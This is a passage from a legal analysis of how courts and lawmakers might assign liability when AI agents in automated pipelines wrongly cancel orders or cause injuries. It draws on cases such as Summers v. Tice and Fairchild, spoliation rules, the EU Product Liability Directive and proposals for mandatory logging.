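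A vendor might also allege that a surviving log is fake. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence but is holding it back, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. Under the draft, a challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The party offering it would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft would not cover a log that one of the manufacturer's engineers had edited by hand, which seems the more likely way to falsify one.

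### The English presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), this presumption replaced a 1984 statute in 2000. The statute had required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could admit a document it produced, and the Law Commission had recommended its repeal in 1997. If the other side shows that the software may have malfunctioned, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it worked.

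This presumption contributed to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of sub-postmasters on the basis of figures from the Post Office's faulty Horizon accounting software. In early 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed that any change cover evidence that software generates, such as the output of automated fraud detection, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as emails and photographs.

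Reform has been slow. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption, then withdrew it after ministers engaged with her concerns. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He asked whether the civil rules would follow. Lord Beamish thought the government considered the whole subject "too hard to deal with". The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for June show that its members agreed their rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that was a matter for the common law. The presumption is also a common-law rule, so new procedural rules might require more disclosure about software without removing the presumption.

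The presumption would not help Vendor A much, because a language model can run exactly as its makers intended and still flag an honest supplier as a fraud. It would help the manufacturer more if the manufacturer's log had survived. A court could then presume that the logging software had worked, and Vendor C would need some reason to doubt it. In the same debate, as Parallel Parliament records, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could challenge the presumption without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

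### Proof when all the suspects were careless

Courts have sometimes relaxed the ordinary rules for claimants who could prove that someone in a group had harmed them but not which member. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (California, 1944), Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with shoulder pain that developed into paralysis. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him. The court let him proceed against everyone who had been in charge of his body or of the instruments that might have caused the injury, and left them to explain what had happened. This approach applied only if the injury was of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without carelessness, its cause was within the defendants' control, and the patient had not contributed to it.

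The supplier is in a similar position because everything happened inside systems it could not see. The comparison works best for the missing evidence behind the flag. Either the integrator's filter removed it or Vendor C's agent ignored it, and only those two companies could know which. But false flags can happen without carelessness, because even a well-tested screening agent makes some mistakes. Unlike the hospital staff who treated Ybarra, the vendors had not taken the supplier into their care, and courts have rarely extended the case far beyond medicine.

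*Ybarra* was partly meant to stop colleagues from protecting one another by staying silent. Competing vendors would readily blame each other, but none of them can see inside the others' agents, so putting pressure on them may produce accusations without new facts. When the case went back to trial, all the defendants testified that they had seen nothing go wrong, and the judge held them all liable anyway.

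For the two flags, *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948) is a closer match. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, Charles Summers, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell whose. The court held both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could prove that the pellet was not his. It reasoned that both had wronged Summers, and that it would be unfair for both to escape liability because he could not prove which one had hit him. The rule applies when every defendant was careless toward the claimant, only some of them caused the harm, and the claimant has sued everyone who might have caused it.

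Vendors A and B are like the two hunters in *Summers*. Both were careless and both their agents raised a false flag, but only one flag cancelled the order. If a court followed *Summers*, the supplier could collect $600,000 from either vendor, because without the deleted log neither could prove that its agent's flag wasn't the one that cancelled the order.

The argument weakens if only one agent raised a flag and nobody knows which. Vendor A would argue that it was like a hunter who never fired. The supplier would answer that both vendors were careless in selling an untested agent, and that both agents then screened the supplier. A court might accept that, but doing so would extend *Summers* to a defendant whose agent may have assessed the supplier correctly. If Vendor B had tested its agent thoroughly, *Summers* would not apply, because one vendor would have done nothing wrong. The supplier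 has to prove carelessness in the ordinary way, and the missing log may have contained that evidence too. Test reports and instructions from before the run are the most likely substitutes.

### Liability by market share and by risk

The *Summers* rule is harsh on defendants when there are many of them, because each is unlikely to have caused the harm. Judith Sindell developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let her sue a group of manufacturers that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

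Two features of DES made this reasonable. The companies used the same formula, so a company with 10% of the sales probably caused about 10% of the injuries. And there were thousands of victims, so over many lawsuits each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done.

Agents from different vendors are not interchangeable in this way. Suppose the manufacturer's orchestrator picks a credit agent from a marketplace for each check. Vendor D handles 80% of the checks and Vendor E handles 20%, and no record shows which one assessed the supplier. If liability followed market share, D would pay $480,000 and E would pay $120,000. But if D's agent raises one false flag in 1,000 checks and E's raises one in 100, then over 10,000 checks D's agent raises 8 and E's raises 20. There is therefore about a 71% chance that the flag was E's. If liability followed that risk, D would pay about $171,000 and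 E about $429,000.

A market-share rule would suit a defect that several vendors inherited from one model, provided the defect made their agents fail at similar rates. The rule would also need many victims so that errors in dividing liability among the vendors could even out, which cannot happen with one supplier and one cancelled order.

English law adopted liability based on risk in asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust at several employers, each in breach of its duty, and developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Doctors could not determine which employer's dust had caused it. As an exception to the usual rules of causation, the House of Lords held each employer liable because it had materially increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords decided that each employer should pay only for its share of the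 risk. Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma within months and let victims claim full damages from any one liable employer, but *Barker* can still apply to other harms that fall within the *Fairchild* exception.

If Vendor A's agent had raised three false flags for every two from Vendor B's, A would pay $360,000 and B $240,000 under *Barker*. If B were insolvent, the supplier would lose B's share, whereas under *Summers* it could collect the full amount from A.

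An English court would probably not go that far. The Lords confined the *Fairchild* exception to risks that operate in substantially the same way. They had earlier refused to relax the rules in *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), where a premature baby's blindness had several possible causes and only one involved the hospital's negligence. The two false flags operate in much the same way, since each is a message that leads the orchestrator to cancel. A filter that deletes evidence and an agent that ignores it are less alike, so *Fairchild* would be a weaker precedent in the dispute between Vendor C and the integrator.

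The reason the evidence is missing matters even more. No worker with mesothelioma could have proved which dust was responsible, however good the employers' records were. The supplier lacks evidence only because the manufacturer deleted a file. Judges already have ways to deal with deleted files, and would probably use those before extending a doctrine designed for cases where science cannot identify the cause.

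### Lost and withheld records

American federal courts deal with lost electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule applies when a party should have preserved records for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot replace what it lost. The judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side. Before telling the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, the judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

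The manufacturer would probably face no penalty for deleting its log, because it did so on a routine schedule, ten days before it heard from the supplier. If the supplier had written on the day of the cancellation, asking the manufacturer to preserve everything, the deletion would have been very hard to defend. The supplier would need to send similar letters to the vendors, but it may not know who they are. In England it could ask a court for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which would require the manufacturer to name the vendors whose agents had screened the supplier, if it still knew. The order is named after a case in which the House of Lords made customs officials identify the importers of a chemical that infringed a patent.

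English judges have more freedom to draw inferences. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice kept the stones. Because the goldsmith would not produce them, the court told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) applied similar reasoning to evidence that never existed. An employer had failed in its duty to measure noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal held that judges should therefore view a deafened worker's evidence generously. By analogy, a vendor that had promised to log every handoff and didn't would be in a weaker position than one that had promised nothing.

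### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does more than any of these cases to help an injured person with little evidence. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it defines products to include software. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

The new Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so for some years a single pipeline may contain agents under both regimes. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. If a state is late, a claimant there cannot enforce the Directive against a private company and would depend on judges being able to interpret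 existing national law in line with it.

The supplier in the cancelled order can't use the Directive, because only a natural person (a human being) can claim under it for their own damage. The Directive covers only death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Even a sole trader could not claim for the cancelled order, because a lost sale is not one of the kinds of damage covered.

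The forklift that tipped over because an agent underestimated the weight of some steel drums is a better test. If the accident broke the driver's leg and he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help with a trace of several hundred pages.

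The driver still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive lets him rely on several presumptions:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
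| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

The defendant can rebut each of them. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a vendor that logged nothing may have nothing to disclose. The driver could then argue that the vendor broke a mandatory safety rule by not keeping logs, but the AI Act's logging duties do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

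The Directive's rules on who can be liable also fit pipelines fairly well. A manufacturer is liable for defective components within its control, and so is the component's maker if the component made the product defective. Someone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, so a warehouse company that assembled its own pipeline of agents might be liable as one, though nobody has tested that reading. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider how other connected products can be expected to affect it. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as a review agent is, they must also consider any failure to do so, which would count against its vendor.

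If several companies are liable for the same damage, the driver can claim full compensation from any of them, and no contract can limit what he recovers. A third party's carelessness does not reduce his claim. The company that pays can then seek reimbursement from the others under national law, unless the defective component was software from a small company and the manufacturer had agreed to waive that right. The three-year time limit does not start until the driver knows, or should know, which company can be held liable.

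The presumptions do not go as far as *Summers*. If two vendors' agents each estimated the weight of some loads, and nobody knows which one handled the drums, the driver could show a 50% chance that each agent was defective, and a court might not consider that likely. He would do better to treat the whole pipeline as one defective product and sue whoever put it together.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have covered carelessness. It was open to companies as well as people, so the supplier might have been able to use it. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. But the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, and the supplier could not have done so against either vendor with two false flags and no log.

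### Proposals for changing the rules

Srinivasan would start by legally requiring companies to record, for every handoff, which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity tied to its developer. She argues that without such records a court has no evidence for dividing fault, and that failures in automated trading and decentralised finance have repeatedly shown the need to build in tracing beforehand. Much of the technology exists, but she thinks a legal duty to use it is missing. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace an agent's action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that person had delegated, and contest it afterward.

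The main objection to compulsory logging is that it may be expensive, intrusive and still inconclusive. Even with a complete log, the vendors' lawyers would argue about what each company should have done. Courts routinely decide such questions, but they can't determine which flag the orchestrator opened if nobody recorded it. The cost objection is stronger for small, low-risk tasks, where a legislature could reasonably require less logging.

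Srinivasan also suggests, as one of several options, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. This would give claimants one defendant to start with and give that defendant a strong reason to record handoffs. But it seems unfair in the case of the cancelled order, where the orchestrator did what the manufacturer had configured it to do, and its developer may have sold the same software to thousands of customers. The developer could try to rebut the presumption with the configuration file. But if an outside vendor's agent returns only its result, even a careful developer may be unable to show what went wrong inside that agent. As with the component-parts doctrine, the better target for the presumption is whoever configured the orchestrator, often the deployer or integrator.

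Under a narrower reform, courts would presume that a missing record was unfavorable to the company that was required to keep it. Keeping a log is usually cheap, and only the company that runs the software can do it, so that company should bear the risk of a missing one. But a missing record does not prove carelessness, and privacy law may have required its deletion. The presumptions can also contradict each other. If Vendor C has no record of what its agent received, and the integrator has no record of what its filter sent, a court would have to presume both that the agent ignored the evidence and that the filter removed it before the agent could see it. A legislature could resolve this by holding both companies liable when neither kept its required record, much as the court held both hunters liable in *Summers*. It would have to set the retention period in advance, so that a company following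 a lawful deletion schedule would not be penalized.

Deployer-first liability would spare the supplier most of these problems. The manufacturer would pay the supplier the $600,000 and then recover what it could from the vendors. The supplier already knows who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer also chose the agents, profited from using them and could have required a human to approve cancellations. It can require record-keeping in its contracts, which the supplier could not do.

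Manufacturers would object that they would be paying for other companies' mistakes, especially when liability caps limit what they can recover. Small deployers have little power to negotiate those caps, and vendors that never pay have less reason to improve their agents. A statute could make caps unenforceable against a deployer that has had to compensate an outsider, though vendors would then raise their prices or buy insurance and pass on the cost. The proposal still seems the best of the four for the cancelled order, because only it would reliably get the supplier paid when every log is gone, and it would leave the dispute over evidence to the companies that had a chance to preserve it. It does not help a manufacturer that has no evidence to show its vendors, so it would work much better alongside a duty to log.

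### Cascades with no clear chain

All four proposals assume a chain of events that can be reconstructed or at least presumed, but there may not be one where causation is diffuse. The strongest version of this argument is that a cascade may leave no causal chain that an investigator could defend in court, even with perfect records.

Suppose Vendor B's agent lowers the supplier's credit score by two points because one customer paid late. Agents at three other manufacturers see the lower score and ask for shorter payment terms. The supplier's cash runs down, Vendor B's agent lowers the score again, and within a day the supplier has lost most of its orders. Each agent's response is reasonable given the information it received. An investigator replays the day 100 times, and the supplier's orders collapse in 40 of the runs. When the investigator removes any one agent's action and repeats the test,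 the orders still collapse in about 40 of 100 runs.

In that case no single action made a measurable difference, so picking one as the cause would be arbitrary. But the investigator can also test the design. If adding a rule that a score may fall only once a day reduces the collapses from 40 to 2, the lack of that rule is a cause a court could understand. The claim that cascades have no defensible causal chain is therefore too strong in general, though it is more convincing as a warning against looking for one guilty agent.

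The harder problem may be finding anyone at fault. If no reasonable company would have thought of the rule, nobody was careless, and the supplier recovers nothing under *Ybarra*, *Summers* or *Fairchild*. It could still recover under a deployer-first rule if liability did not depend on fault, but a legislature would have to decide which of the four manufacturers counted as the deployer of a cascade that none of them had set up. When nobody can be held liable under the EU Directive, or the liable companies are insolvent, member states may pay people with physical injuries from a compensation scheme, preferably one that does not use public revenue.
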